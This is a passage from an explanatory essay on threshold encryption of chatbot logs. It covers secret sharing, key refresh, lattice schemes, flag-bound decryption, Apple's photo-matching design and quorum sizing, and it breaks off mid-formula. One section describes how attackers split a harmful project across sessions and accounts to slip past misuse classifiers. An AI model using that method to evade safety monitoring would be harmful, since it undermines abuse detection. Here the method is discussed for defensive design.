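The toy example works modulo 23, with g = 2. The powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so the shares wrap around at 11. The secret key is 7, so the public key is 2⁷ = 128, or 13 modulo 23.

The server picks r = 5. Then c = 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23, and the mask is 13⁵, which is 4 modulo 23. If the log key is 2, the masked log key is 2 × 4 = 8. The server stores the pair (9, 8) with the encrypted conversation.

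Key-holders 1, 3 and 4 agree to open it:

| Key-holder | Share | Partial decryption | Lagrange coefficient | Partial decryption raised to the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9² → 12 | 2 | 12² → 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 9¹⁰ → 18 | 9 | 18⁹ → 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 9¹ → 9 | 1 | 9¹ → 9 |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 6 × 12 × 9 = 648, which is 4 modulo 23. The mask is therefore 4, and dividing 8 by it gives the log key, 2.

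Real systems use much larger numbers. Anyone could break the toy example by trying all eleven secrets until one produced the public key 13. A real secret key is typically a 256-bit number, with around 10⁷⁷ possibilities. Most modern systems also follow the same steps with points on an elliptic curve instead of numbers modulo a prime, which gives the same security with shorter keys.

### Making the key without a dealer

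In Shamir's scheme, the dealer knows the secret. If the provider generated the key, split it and promised to delete its copy, the quorum requirement would hold only if the provider kept that promise. Distributed key generation removes the need for a dealer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes it as a joint process in which the parties create a split key that never exists in one place.

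Each key-holder acts as a dealer for a small part of the key:

1. Each chooses a random polynomial and publishes g raised to the power of each coefficient. This commits them to the polynomial without revealing it.
2. Each privately sends every other key-holder one point on their polynomial.
3. The recipients check their points against the published values. If a point doesn't fit, the recipient complains, and the group excludes a dealer who cannot answer the complaint.
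4. Each key-holder adds up the valid points they have received, including their own. The total is their share of the group's key.

In the toy example, the five might choose the secret contributions 3, 9, 1, 6 and 10. These add up to 29, or 7 modulo 11, a total that nobody has seen. The published versions are 8, 6, 2, 18 and 12, which anyone can multiply to get the public key, 13 modulo 23.

In an early version of this protocol, a dishonest participant could bias the key by looking at the other published values before deciding whether to stay in. Later versions make everyone commit to their values before anyone reveals theirs. The key-holders also need independent devices and software, because a provider that supplied all five sets could program them to send it the shares.

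### False answers and altered ciphertexts

A key-holder may return a wrong partial decryption, by accident or to block a case. If key-holder 3 answered 12 instead of 18, the three answers would combine to 9 instead of 4 and the log would not open. The others would know that something had gone wrong but not who caused it.

David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published a solution in 1992. Their proof lets a key-holder show that they used their real share without revealing it. It relies on a public check value for each key-holder, g raised to the power of their share, which anyone can calculate from the key generation records. For key-holder 1, whose share is 2, the check value is 2² = 4. The proof shows that the power that turns 2 into 4 also turns c = 9 into the partial decryption, 12:

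1. Key-holder 1 picks a random number, say 6, and publishes 2⁶ → 18 and 9⁶ → 3.
2. A hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number, produces a challenge from all the public values. Suppose it is 4.
3. Key-holder 1 publishes 6 + 4 × 2 = 14, or 3 modulo 11. The random 6 hides the share.
4. Anyone can now check that 2³ equals 18 × 4⁴ and that 9³ equals 3 × 12⁴, modulo 23. Both are true, with values of 8 and 16.

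With real parameters, someone who cheats has practically no chance of passing both checks. The person combining the answers can discard a bad one and ask someone else, so in a 3-of-5 system, two saboteurs cannot stop the other three from opening a log.

Altered ciphertexts are more dangerous, because they can trick honest key-holders into opening the wrong log. Suppose the panel has refused to open the log with the pair (9, 8). An insider at the provider multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by the public key, 13. This gives (18, 12) modulo 23, which looks unrelated to the original pair but contains the same log key. The insider attaches the new pair to an alarming request about someone else, and the panel approves it. The key-holders' answers then open the conversation the panel had refused to release.

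To prevent this, the server attaches a proof that it knows r, calculated over the whole ciphertext. The insider does not know the r behind the altered pair, so they cannot produce a valid proof for it. The key-holders check the proof before they start decrypting. Cryptographers call this protection security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, and plain ElGamal lacks it. The proof can also cover a label, which a designer could use to bind a log to its flag.

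### Replacing key-holders

Over the years, key-holders resign, lose devices and get hacked. Shamir pointed out that a group can replace all its shares without changing the secret by moving to a new polynomial with the same value at zero. The key-holders can do this without a dealer. They jointly create a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0, and each adds their point on it to their share.

In the toy example, the key-holders might add z + 4z², which changes the shares from 2, 3, 10, 1 and 9 to 7, 10, 5, 3 and 4. The secret is still 7 and the public key is still 13, so the provider doesn't have to change anything. But old and new shares can't be combined to recover the secret. A thief who stole the old shares of key-holders 1 and 3 and later the new share of key-holder 4 would calculate 9 instead of 7. To succeed, the thief would have to steal three shares between one refresh and the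 next.

Key-holders can bring in new members through a similar procedure. At least three current key-holders split their own shares among the members of the new group, who combine the pieces into new shares. The procedure can also change the size of the group or the quorum.

A refresh protects against thieves only if the key-holders delete their old shares. If key-holders 1, 3 and 4 retire and keep copies of their shares, 2, 10 and 1, those shares still combine to 7. The three can then open every log the provider encrypts with the public key 13, including logs from after they left. Any three people who were key-holders at the same time can do this if they kept their shares from that time, even if one of them is still a key-holder. Shamir noted that a departing member's piece is gone only when that person has made it inaccessible "even to himself", and no outsider can verify this.

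The risk grows with time, as more people have held shares and fewer of them are still supervised. Former key-holders may leave a share on a forgotten laptop or move to a country whose government wants the logs. Brandão and Peralta require designers to discuss how their schemes could recover from leaked shares, but not to build in a recovery procedure. Even a good procedure cannot undo the leak of three shares from the same set.

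### A new key for every period

The group can limit the damage by regularly generating a new, unrelated key. If it does this every month, three key-holders who leave at the end of January cannot open February's logs, because those are encrypted with a different public key.

The key-holders destroy the shares of each key when its logs expire. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days, January's key has to stay available until early March. After that, the January logs are unreadable even if somebody secretly kept a copy of the encrypted files.

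This works even if some shareholders are dishonest. In a 3 of 5 system, only three people need to destroy their shares of the old key, because the remaining two shares reveal nothing about it. Specialised hardware that stores a share and blocks its export would make secret copies harder to create. Any backups must also be destroyed, because a share on a backup tape works as well as the original.

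Logs with different retention periods need different keys. Anthropic, for example, keeps flagged consumer chats for up to two years. If those chats shared a monthly key with ordinary logs, the key-holders would have to keep the key for two years, and copies of ordinary logs could still be opened after the originals were deleted.

Expiry also means that evidence nobody requests in time is lost for good, because the key-holders cannot restore a destroyed key. Before setting the expiry schedule, the provider therefore has to decide how long an investigation might reasonably take.

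### Computing costs and NIST's standards work

Threshold ElGamal requires little computation. A partial decryption on an elliptic curve takes well under a millisecond on a modern laptop, and the proof that it is correct adds a few similar calculations. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* measured half a second for distributing keys to five parties, so creating a new key every month would take about six seconds of computing a year. Getting five people to run the procedure on time would be much more work.

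NIST has not yet standardised threshold decryption. Its January 2026 call invites teams to submit threshold schemes with full specifications, open-source code, measurements and a proof of security against participants who actively cheat. Of the 60 preview descriptions NIST gathered in three rounds, only seven list public-key encryption, the category that includes threshold decryption. About two-thirds cover digital signatures, which cryptocurrency companies use heavily.

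The original timetable set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for complete submissions. NIST later decided to confirm the deadlines only after the last preview talks, which took place on 13 October. Brandão and Peralta expect a first report in about 2027, which will only describe the submissions and help NIST decide what to do next. A provider that wanted to build a quorum system now would have to choose a published scheme and pay for its own expert review.

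The call covers the main operation of threshold ElGamal on an elliptic curve, although ElGamal is not one of the encryption standards it asks teams to split. The NIST submissions on distributed key generation should also be useful for threshold ElGamal.

### Why quantum computers threaten stored logs

A large quantum computer could use an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 to solve the discrete logarithm problem and calculate the group's secret key from its public key. An attacker could do this without help from any key-holder, even if the group had destroyed its shares.

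No such computer exists yet, but an attacker can copy encrypted data today and wait, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Deleting a provider's logs after 30 days does not remove copies already stolen. A person's conversations about their health or politics may still be sensitive in ten years.

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break current public-key encryption are falling quickly. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in a few minutes. That is about a twentieth of the previous estimate. For RSA-2048, another common type of encryption, Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reported that the estimate fell from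 tens of millions of qubits several years ago to 100,000 in February 2026 and then to 10,000. Google, where Babbush and Neven work, plans to replace its vulnerable encryption by 2029. NIST plans to disallow vulnerable public-key encryption by 2035 unless it is combined with a quantum-resistant scheme.

NIST's main quantum-resistant replacement is ML-KEM, which is based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is designed for one person with one private key, and splitting that key among several people is difficult.

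Lattice encryption hides a message behind small random errors. When a key-holder calculates a partial decryption, the errors in it depend slightly on their share of the key, and enough partial decryptions could reveal that share. Key-holders therefore add extra noise to hide this dependence. The ciphertext has to be larger to leave room for the noise, and designers usually limit how many logs the group may decrypt with one key.

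The other difficulty is ML-KEM's protection against altered ciphertexts. The recipient decrypts the message, encrypts it again and checks that the result matches what arrived. A group would have to do this while the message was still split among its members, because revealing it before the check would defeat the protection. The check uses hash functions, which are slow to calculate on split data. Brandão and Peralta therefore focus on the simpler encryption scheme inside ML-KEM and consider a threshold version of a complete standard key exchange likely to be impractical.

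Boudgoust, Lapiha and colleagues (2026), in *IND-CCA Lattice Threshold KEM under 30 KiB*, present a new lattice scheme designed for groups. Its ciphertexts are less than 30 KiB, down from 540 KiB in an earlier scheme, and it keeps the protection against altered ciphertexts. The team is developing it further for NIST under the name Amber. *Amber* (Boudgoust, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way for any T of N key-holders to decrypt together.

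In January, Lapiha (2026) presented two versions for a quorum of 32. The first had ciphertexts of 28,544 bytes and could serve groups of up to about a thousand, but a misbehaving key-holder could stop a decryption. The second could complete a decryption despite misbehaviour, but its ciphertexts were slightly larger and it suited groups of up to about 64. Both needed three rounds of messages, whereas in threshold ElGamal each key-holder sends one answer. When Boudgoust (2026) presented the scheme in May, she said a small bug in the parameter-selection script had slightly changed the published numbers, though ciphertexts still fit within 30 KiB.

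The limit on decryptions would hardly matter for chat logs, because even the more restrictive version allows 2²⁵, or about 34 million, enough for more than 90 years at a thousand logs a day. Ciphertext size is a bigger problem, because each ciphertext takes 28,544 bytes, about as much as 5,000 words of English, and would often be larger than the conversation it protects. Threshold ElGamal on an elliptic curve needs less than 200 bytes.

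*Pilvi* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) is an alternative. According to its abstract, published by the cryptographers' association IACR (2025), ciphertexts range from 14 to 58 KB and partial decryptions from 1 to 4 KB for groups of up to 32. In January 2026, Cini and colleagues corrected mistakes in one of their proofs. Such corrections are normal in new research, but they are a good reason not to rely on one of these schemes alone to protect years of private conversations.

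### The new attack on structured lattices

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, the more efficient type that ML-KEM uses. As the lattice grows in a particular way, the difficulty of breaking it rises much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that the standards use structures far too small for the attack to be practical, and advises organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now.

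Experts in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) reached a similar conclusion. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. But CIRG expects the attack to improve and doesn't yet know whether that will threaten the standards.

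Amber also relies on structured lattices. CIRG's estimates are for NIST's standards, so cryptographers would have to assess Amber's parameters separately. NIST's list includes threshold schemes built on other mathematics. One is THQC, a threshold version of HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes and which NIST is preparing to standardise.

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. For a chat log, the server could split the log key into two random halves, encrypt one with threshold ElGamal and the other with a lattice scheme, and tie the two ciphertexts together so that nobody could swap either one. An attacker would have to break both schemes to read the log. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) notes that common internet protocols already use hybrids, and gives the sudden break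 of SIKE in 2022 as an example of how quickly a new scheme can fail. SIKE had been a serious candidate for standardisation, but ordinary computers could break it.

### A simpler design for small groups

A group of five may not need a special threshold scheme to resist quantum computers. The server could use Shamir's method to split each log key into five shares and encrypt each share with a different key-holder's ML-KEM public key. To open a log, three key-holders decrypt their shares and send them to whoever combines them. There is no group key to generate or rebuild. As the dealer, the server briefly knows the log key, but it already has the readable conversation at that moment, so this gives it no additional power.

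An ML-KEM ciphertext at the middle security level is 1,088 bytes. With five key-holders, the ciphertexts and encrypted shares would take less than 6 KB per log, about a fifth of what Amber needs. The size grows with each key-holder, and the advantage over Amber disappears at around 25. Adding an elliptic-curve key for each person would make this a hybrid scheme and add a few hundred bytes, using components that web browsers already support.

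A faulty or dishonest server could hand out shares that do not fit together, and the key-holders would discover this only when they tried to open the log. An attested enclave would make this less likely. The server should also store a fingerprint of each share so that a key-holder cannot return a false one unnoticed. A new key-holder cannot open logs from before they joined, so their predecessor has to remain available until those logs expire. This is a minor inconvenience for logs kept for 30 days, but it could be a serious problem for flagged logs kept for two years.

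Retired key-holders who keep their private keys are as dangerous here as in threshold ElGamal, so each person would still need a new key for every period. Regular replacement also makes it easier for the provider to switch schemes at the start of the next period if a mathematical discovery makes the current one look weak, although copies of older logs would still have only the old protection.

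## Limiting the quorum to flagged conversations

Threshold decryption works the same way on every log, flagged or not. In the toy example, key-holders 1, 3 and 4 recovered the mask from the number 9, and the same calculation would have worked whatever the log contained. Any three of the five key-holders can open any ciphertext they obtain. To promise that overseers can read only flagged conversations, a provider has to add a safeguard to the scheme, and some possible safeguards would stop only honest key-holders.

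### Deleting unflagged logs

The provider's software can delete each unflagged log as soon as the scan ends and encrypt only the flagged ones to the quorum. Colluding key-holders then have no unflagged logs to open. Users would still have to believe that the software deletes these logs, and running it in an attested enclave could make that credible.

Most users want to see their old chats, so their history would need a separate key that only their devices hold. Without one, the history would be a second archive that could be read without the quorum.

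Once unflagged conversations are deleted, nobody can go back and find the ones the classifier should have flagged. If the provider learns in March how a group of attackers worked, it cannot search February's deleted conversations for the same method. Even so, a provider whose main fear is collusion should probably start with deletion, because it leaves colluders no unflagged conversations to open.

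The provider could go further and keep no logs until a panel has approved monitoring a particular user. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) calls access "prospective" if investigators can read only what a suspect sends after a warrant takes effect, and "retrospective" if they can also read earlier messages. Prospective access is much easier to control, but a chatbot provider that relied on it would lose the flagged conversation.

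### Binding the flag to the log

If the provider keeps unflagged logs, it can at least label them. The server already creates a new key for each conversation, and it can also write a label, such as "no flag" or "cyber, severity 3", that is covered by the proof attached to the ciphertext. If an insider later changes the label, the proof becomes invalid and honest key-holders will refuse the log.

Colluding key-holders can ignore the label because decryption does not depend on it. A dishonest server could also falsely label a conversation as flagged.

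To guard against a dishonest server, the classifier runs in an attested enclave and signs a certificate containing the log's fingerprint, the category, the severity and the version of the rules it applied. The provider cannot forge the signature, and the key-holders' devices check it before they compute anything.

Whether a certificate stops collusion depends on where the key-holders keep their shares. Someone whose share is a file on a laptop can use it without checking the certificate. If each share is stored in a hardware module that responds only to valid certificates, three colluders have to break three modules or obtain a false certificate. This makes collusion much harder, but everyone has to trust the modules' manufacturer.

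The enclave could also hold part of the key. The server would split each log key into two random halves and encrypt one to the quorum and the other to the enclave. The enclave would release its half only for flagged logs. Colluding key-holders could not open an unflagged log unless they also broke the enclave, probably with the provider's help. If a failure wiped the enclave's key, every stored log would become unreadable, so the provider would need a backup as well protected as the original.

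Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems*, built a system with several such layers to find out who first sent an abusive message. The platform can pass a message on only after enough recipients report it. A regulator can then read it only if it is on the regulator's blocklist. A moderator reviews the regulator's decision, and the platform removes the last layer to learn the sender's identity. One honest participant is enough to prevent abuse, even if all the others collude, but this also means that any participant who is offline or obstructive can block every case. A chatbot provider could reduce this risk by giving one layer to the classifier's enclave and another to a 3-of-5 quorum.

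### Encryption that opens on proof

Ideally, encryption alone would enforce the condition, without any hardware or trusted party. *Witness Encryption and its Applications* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) proposed a way to do this. The sender encrypts a message to a statement, and anyone who has a proof of the statement, called a witness, can decrypt it. For example, a sender could lock a message with a sudoku so that any correct solution opens it. If the sudoku has no solution, nobody can open the message.

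A chatbot's server might encrypt each log to the statement "an approved classifier flagged this log and the panel published its approval". Colluding key-holders could not open an unflagged log, because they would have no proof of that statement.

Green and colleagues studied a similar system for encrypted messages, in which police can open a message only after a judge approves a warrant and information about the warrant appears in a public record. They proved that any retrospective system with these guarantees implies a strong form of witness encryption for a related type of statement. The usual alternative is a master key that can open every past message, and a thief could use it without leaving a trace. A quorum also holds a master key, split among its members.

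Witness encryption for arbitrary statements is far from practical. In February 2026, Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues presented what they believed was the most efficient version so far in *Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs*, and estimated that one ciphertext would take up hundreds of terabytes. In August, three of the same researchers and a colleague broke it in *Breaking ADP-Based Witness Encryption* (El Gebali, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026). Their attack recovered the message directly from the ciphertext without a witness, and also worked on the scheme's 2020 predecessor.

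Garg, Hajiabadi and colleagues (2025) pointed out that versions for particular kinds of statement can be efficient. Slides from a talk that NIST hosts list threshold encryption as one such version, since it opens a message on proof that enough key-holders took part. A scheme could also accept the enclave's signature on a flag as the proof. But whoever controlled the signing key could produce a proof for any log, so users would again have to trust the enclave.

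### Apple's threshold of 30 photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that tied decryption to evidence of wrongdoing. It was meant to find known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. It used secret sharing, but the threshold was a number of matching photos, and no group of people had to agree. According to Apple (2021), it would work as follows:

1. Child safety organisations supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple keeps only those that at least two organisations under different governments have submitted independently, and puts them on every iPhone in encrypted form.
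2. When a user uploads a photo, the phone compares its fingerprint with the list without learning the result. It attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" containing a small copy of the photo.
3. If the photo matches, Apple's server obtains one share of a key, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains. If it doesn't match, the server learns nothing about it.
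4. Once the server has enough shares, it can rebuild the key and open the vouchers of the matching photos. Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30.
5. A second, independent fingerprint test checks the matches. An Apple employee then looks at the small copies and, if they show abuse, closes the account and reports it.

Below the threshold, the server could still have counted an account's matches. To prevent this, the phone would sometimes send a fake voucher that the server could not tell from a real one.

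Apple tested the fingerprints on 100 million harmless photos and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed one error per million photos and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging an account stayed below one in a trillion. At that rate, an account with a million harmless photos would collect one false match on average. If errors are independent, the chance of it collecting 30 false matches would be around 1 in 10³³.

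Critics were more worried about what else Apple might search for. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report by 14 security experts, argued that only policy decisions kept the scanning from expanding to other material that interested governments. EFF, an American digital rights group, called the features a backdoor to surveillance and censorship. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla noted on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that nothing in the system prevented Apple from scanning photos that never left the phone. Anticipating some of these objections, Apple promised to refuse requests to add other images and planned to publish a fingerprint of the list so that auditors could check it.

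Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. In a letter to a campaign group the following August, Apple (2023) largely adopted its critics' argument. It asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. It concluded that it could not build the system without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

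In *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*, Bartusek, Garg and colleagues found that Apple's protocol limited the size of the list but let Apple choose what was on it. Their later protocol lets users verify, without seeing the items, that one or more outside bodies approved everything on the list. The protocol identifies a sender after a single illegal message, which Nguyen, Susilo and colleagues (2024) criticised as too strict for everyday use.

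A chatbot provider could adopt the match threshold. The enclave would lock an account's flagged logs with an extra key and release one share of that key with each flag. If the threshold were three, even colluding key-holders could not open a log from an account with one or two flags. But some misuse is serious enough to investigate after one conversation, so the provider would probably need an exception for the most severe categories.

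### Pattison and Hopper's committee of moderators

Pattison and Hopper (2023), in *Committee Moderation on Encrypted Messaging Platforms*, used a threshold of people. Their protocol, Cerberus, is for messaging services such as WhatsApp, where the company cannot read messages but a recipient can report one. It extends an earlier protocol called Hecate, in which a single moderator can identify the sender of a reported message. In Cerberus, k of n moderators have to agree:

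1. Before sending a message, the user's app requests a token that contains the user's identity, encrypted with the moderators' joint public key. The method is threshold ElGamal.
2. Each moderator checks that the token contains the right identity and contributes a share of a signature. Enough shares form one valid signature.
3. The app sends the token with the message and adds a signature that ties the two together. Both stay with the message if people forward it.
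4. A recipient who objects to the message sends it to all the moderators with its token.
5. Each moderator who thinks the message requires action returns a partial decryption. If k of them do so, the results combine to reveal the original sender.

Pattison and Hopper timed a working version. With five moderators, creating a token took 3.06 milliseconds and handling a report took 0.904 milliseconds. With seven, these steps took 4.61 and 1.18 milliseconds. Creating tokens was around 50 times slower than in Hecate, partly because Pattison and Hopper used slower hardware, but they estimated that the servers for all of WhatsApp would cost less than $100 a day.

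When a message is reported, moderators see the full text and vote on whether to reveal its author. A chatbot panel would have the opposite problem, since the provider knows the account but the panel has to vote before anyone reads the text. Wang and colleagues object to designs that show every reported message to every server, because they reduce privacy. A chatbot panel could limit the loss by voting on the flag and letting only one or two people read the text.

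Colluding moderators in Cerberus cannot identify who sent an unreported message because they never receive it. A chatbot lacks that protection because its provider stores every log and could pass any of them to the key-holders.

A chatbot system would need to change two details of Cerberus. Each vote in Cerberus is a partial decryption, so the votes for a failed request remain usable. The moderators also see each user's identity when they approve a token. A moderator who secretly kept those records could presumably recognise the token in a later report and identify the sender without the other moderators.

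*Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports* (Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian, 2026) describes a system that lets users choose among several approved moderators instead of requiring a group to agree. That makes sense for a dispute between friends, but a person planning an attack would choose the most lenient overseer.

### Why most flags would be false

Restricting the quorum to flagged logs protects people only if the flags are reasonably accurate. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. It would produce 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of the flags would be right. A panel that approved every request would open roughly eleven harmless conversations for each harmful one.

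This happens because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than improving detection, since even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful conversations, only 9% of its flags would be correct.

Published false-positive rates vary widely. SealCall, the encrypted checker for AI agents, wrongly blocked 11.2% of safe actions. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block questions about topics such as chemical and biological weapons, are much closer to what a chatbot provider would use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, and in January 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. The table applies each rate to the same million conversations and assumes 90% detection in every row. It also treats all of Anthropic's refusals as mistakes, which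 makes those two rows slightly pessimistic.

| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | SealCall, agent actions | 112,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.38% | Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | Example above | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | Hypothetical | 100 | 47% |

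Apple's error rate of three in 100 million photos would produce practically no false flags. But Apple was looking for copies of known pictures, while a person asking for help with an attack can use words nobody has written before.

False flags also accumulate over time. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

Requiring several flags would help less than it did in Apple's design, because a classifier's mistakes about one person are not independent. A novelist writing about a poisoner may trigger it with every chapter, and a toxicologist may trigger it every working day. Adding a second classifier has the same limitation, because two classifiers that both react to talk of poison will often make the same mistake. If the second kept 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, 81 true and 10 false flags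 would remain, and 89% of those flags would be right, but shared mistakes would leave more false flags than that.

### Misuse spread over sessions and accounts

An attacker can also avoid the classifier by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. One conversation might be about a chemical's boiling point, another about ventilation and a third about an office building's opening hours. OpenAI warns that attackers may coordinate across accounts, so no single account shows the whole plan.

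These connections are hard to find because each log is encrypted with its own random key, which makes two logs about the same building look as unrelated as any other two. The classifier could compare them only before encryption, but the first conversation may take place weeks before the one that makes it suspicious. By then the first log carries the label "no flag", or the server has deleted it. A certificate is more flexible than a label because the enclave can later sign one that lists the earlier logs, if it can still recognise them.

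One option is a rolling window, in which software can read and compare the most recent conversations. If the provider's staff can read the window too, the quorum protects much less. If the provider deletes logs after 30 days, a 30-day window would leave the quorum nothing to protect. With a seven-day window, the quorum would protect each conversation only for the 23 days before deletion, and the newest conversations are usually the ones an investigator or a snooping employee wants most.

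Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models is a window of this kind, though with strict limits on who may see the data. Other industries are arguing about retention too. The Next Web reported that Flock Safety, an American surveillance company, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

Keeping the window inside an enclave is better. The software could compare conversations and show staff only the flags, and people would still need the quorum to read the text. But the enclave would have to be able to decrypt the whole window without the key-holders. Someone who broke into it would get weeks of conversations, whereas an enclave that deleted each log after scanning it would expose only the live ones. The provider could not limit the damage by giving each user a separate enclave, because the software would have to compare different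 users' conversations to find coordinated accounts.

The provider could keep less than the full text. After each conversation, the enclave might update the account's score in each category of misuse, letting old points fade over a few months. This would catch someone who repeatedly tested the model's safeguards. It would probably miss the questions about boiling points and ventilation, because each one scores close to zero. A short summary of each conversation would catch more, but if it were detailed enough to reveal a plan, it could also reveal an illness or an affair.

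For a consumer service, the best compromise is probably to use a short window inside an enclave and keep the scores for longer. This approach would miss some slow, careful attackers. A provider that finds that unacceptable for its most dangerous models could use a longer window for those models alone.

### Who controls the classifier's rules

If key-holders can open only flagged logs, whoever writes the classifier's rules decides what they can open. A provider that changed the rules to flag every conversation could get a valid certificate for every log, and neither the encryption nor the hardware modules would stop it. Smaller, less obvious changes could also have large effects, such as lowering the score needed for a flag from 0.9 to 0.5 or adding "extremism" to a list of categories.

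Apple's critics raised the same problem, and it is harder to solve for a chatbot. Bartusek and colleagues can prove that a list contains only approved images because each image is either on the approved list or not, but a language model's classification of "extremism" has no such clear boundary. Two organisations could approve the same instruction and later discover that the classifier applied it to peaceful protesters.

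The key-holders could require their approval for every change to the rules, just as both sides must sign a changed Plan in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*. Each certificate already records which version of the rules the classifier applied, so the key-holders' modules could reject any certificate that lists an unapproved version. The key-holders could test a new version by running it on a fixed set of conversations, including some by novelists, nurses and political activists, to see which ones it flags.

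New rules should apply only to conversations held after the rules are approved. Otherwise a government that gained influence over the provider and the key-holders could add a category and search the past month for people who had discussed it while it was still permitted. To prevent this, the server can include the current version of the rules in each log's label, and the modules would refuse certificates based on a later version. The provider could then no longer search old logs for newly discovered attacks, which is a real loss, but the temptation to misuse that power would be strong.

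Publishing the full rules would help attackers avoid them. The provider could instead publish the categories, a fingerprint of the exact rules and the number of flags in each category every month. If flags suddenly rose from 0.1% of conversations to 2%, outsiders would know something had changed, but not what.

A hard limit on decryptions would reduce the harm if other safeguards failed. Green and colleagues propose public rules, enforced by cryptography, that can restrict how many messages investigators decrypt and how many people they target. With a million conversations and about 1,090 expected flags, the key-holders' modules might be set to open no more than 1,500 logs. Bad rules could still expose people, but no more than 1,500 of them.

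## Choosing the key-holders and the size of the quorum

A quorum fails if enough key-holders collude to open a log without approval, or if too few are available to open one that the panel has approved. Raising the threshold t makes collusion harder but lockouts more likely. In 2025 an association of cryptographers required every key-holder to take part in decrypting its election result, and lost the result because not all of them could.

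### The cryptologists' election of 2025

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the main academic conferences on cryptography and elects its leaders with an online system called Helios. Helios adds up the encrypted votes, so the key-holders, called trustees, need to decrypt only the totals. The trustees in 2025 were the three members of the election committee, Rodríguez-Henríquez, Yung and Fiore (IACR, 2025), and all three had to take part in the decryption.

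Turner reported in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that IACR's voting for seven posts ran from 17 October to 16 November. Two trustees then supplied their parts of the decryption, but Moti Yung had irretrievably lost his private key, which IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Yung had helped to develop threshold cryptography in the 1990s, so the problem was hardly a lack of expertise. IACR cancelled the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him.

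IACR had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. Helios also had no option for a smaller quorum, according to the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025). For the rerun, IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures. In the comments on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), one reader pointed out that two trustees could now collude, and another recommended a 3-of-5 rule.

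### How many members a quorum needs

Suppose that c of the n key-holders are dishonest. They must not be able to open a log by themselves, so the quorum t must be at least c + 1. They may also refuse to help with a proper request, so the n − c honest members must be able to form a quorum without them, which requires n − c ≥ t. Together, these conditions give n − c ≥ c + 1, or n ≥ 2c + 1. A group that wants to tolerate two dishonest members therefore needs at least five people and a quorum of three.

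Honest members will sometimes be ill or on holiday. If m of them may be absent at the same time, the group needs m more people, so n ≥ 2c + m + 1. A group of seven can tolerate two dishonest and two absent members, still with a quorum of three.

A very high t can make collusion easier if the group generates its key carelessly. In *REACTIVE*, a study of trustees in electronic elections, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira describe an attack on a well-known method of distributed key generation. In their 3 of 3 example, two participants are dishonest. One of them waits for the others to publish their values, then chooses a group key whose secret that participant already knows and calculates values that will produce the key and pass all the honest participant's checks.

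The attack works whenever there are fewer than t honest members. In a 4-of-5 group, two colluders could therefore obtain the whole key, even though the rule should stop as many as three. The advance commitments described earlier prevent this, as do proofs that each participant knows the secrets behind their values.

### The odds of a wrongful opening and of a lockout

The conditions above show what a group can survive but not how likely it is to need to. Suppose each key-holder is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others. A wrongful opening is possible if at least t of them are corrupt:

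P(wrongful opening) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from t to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If each key-holder is available with probability a, a lockout happens when fewer than t can answer:

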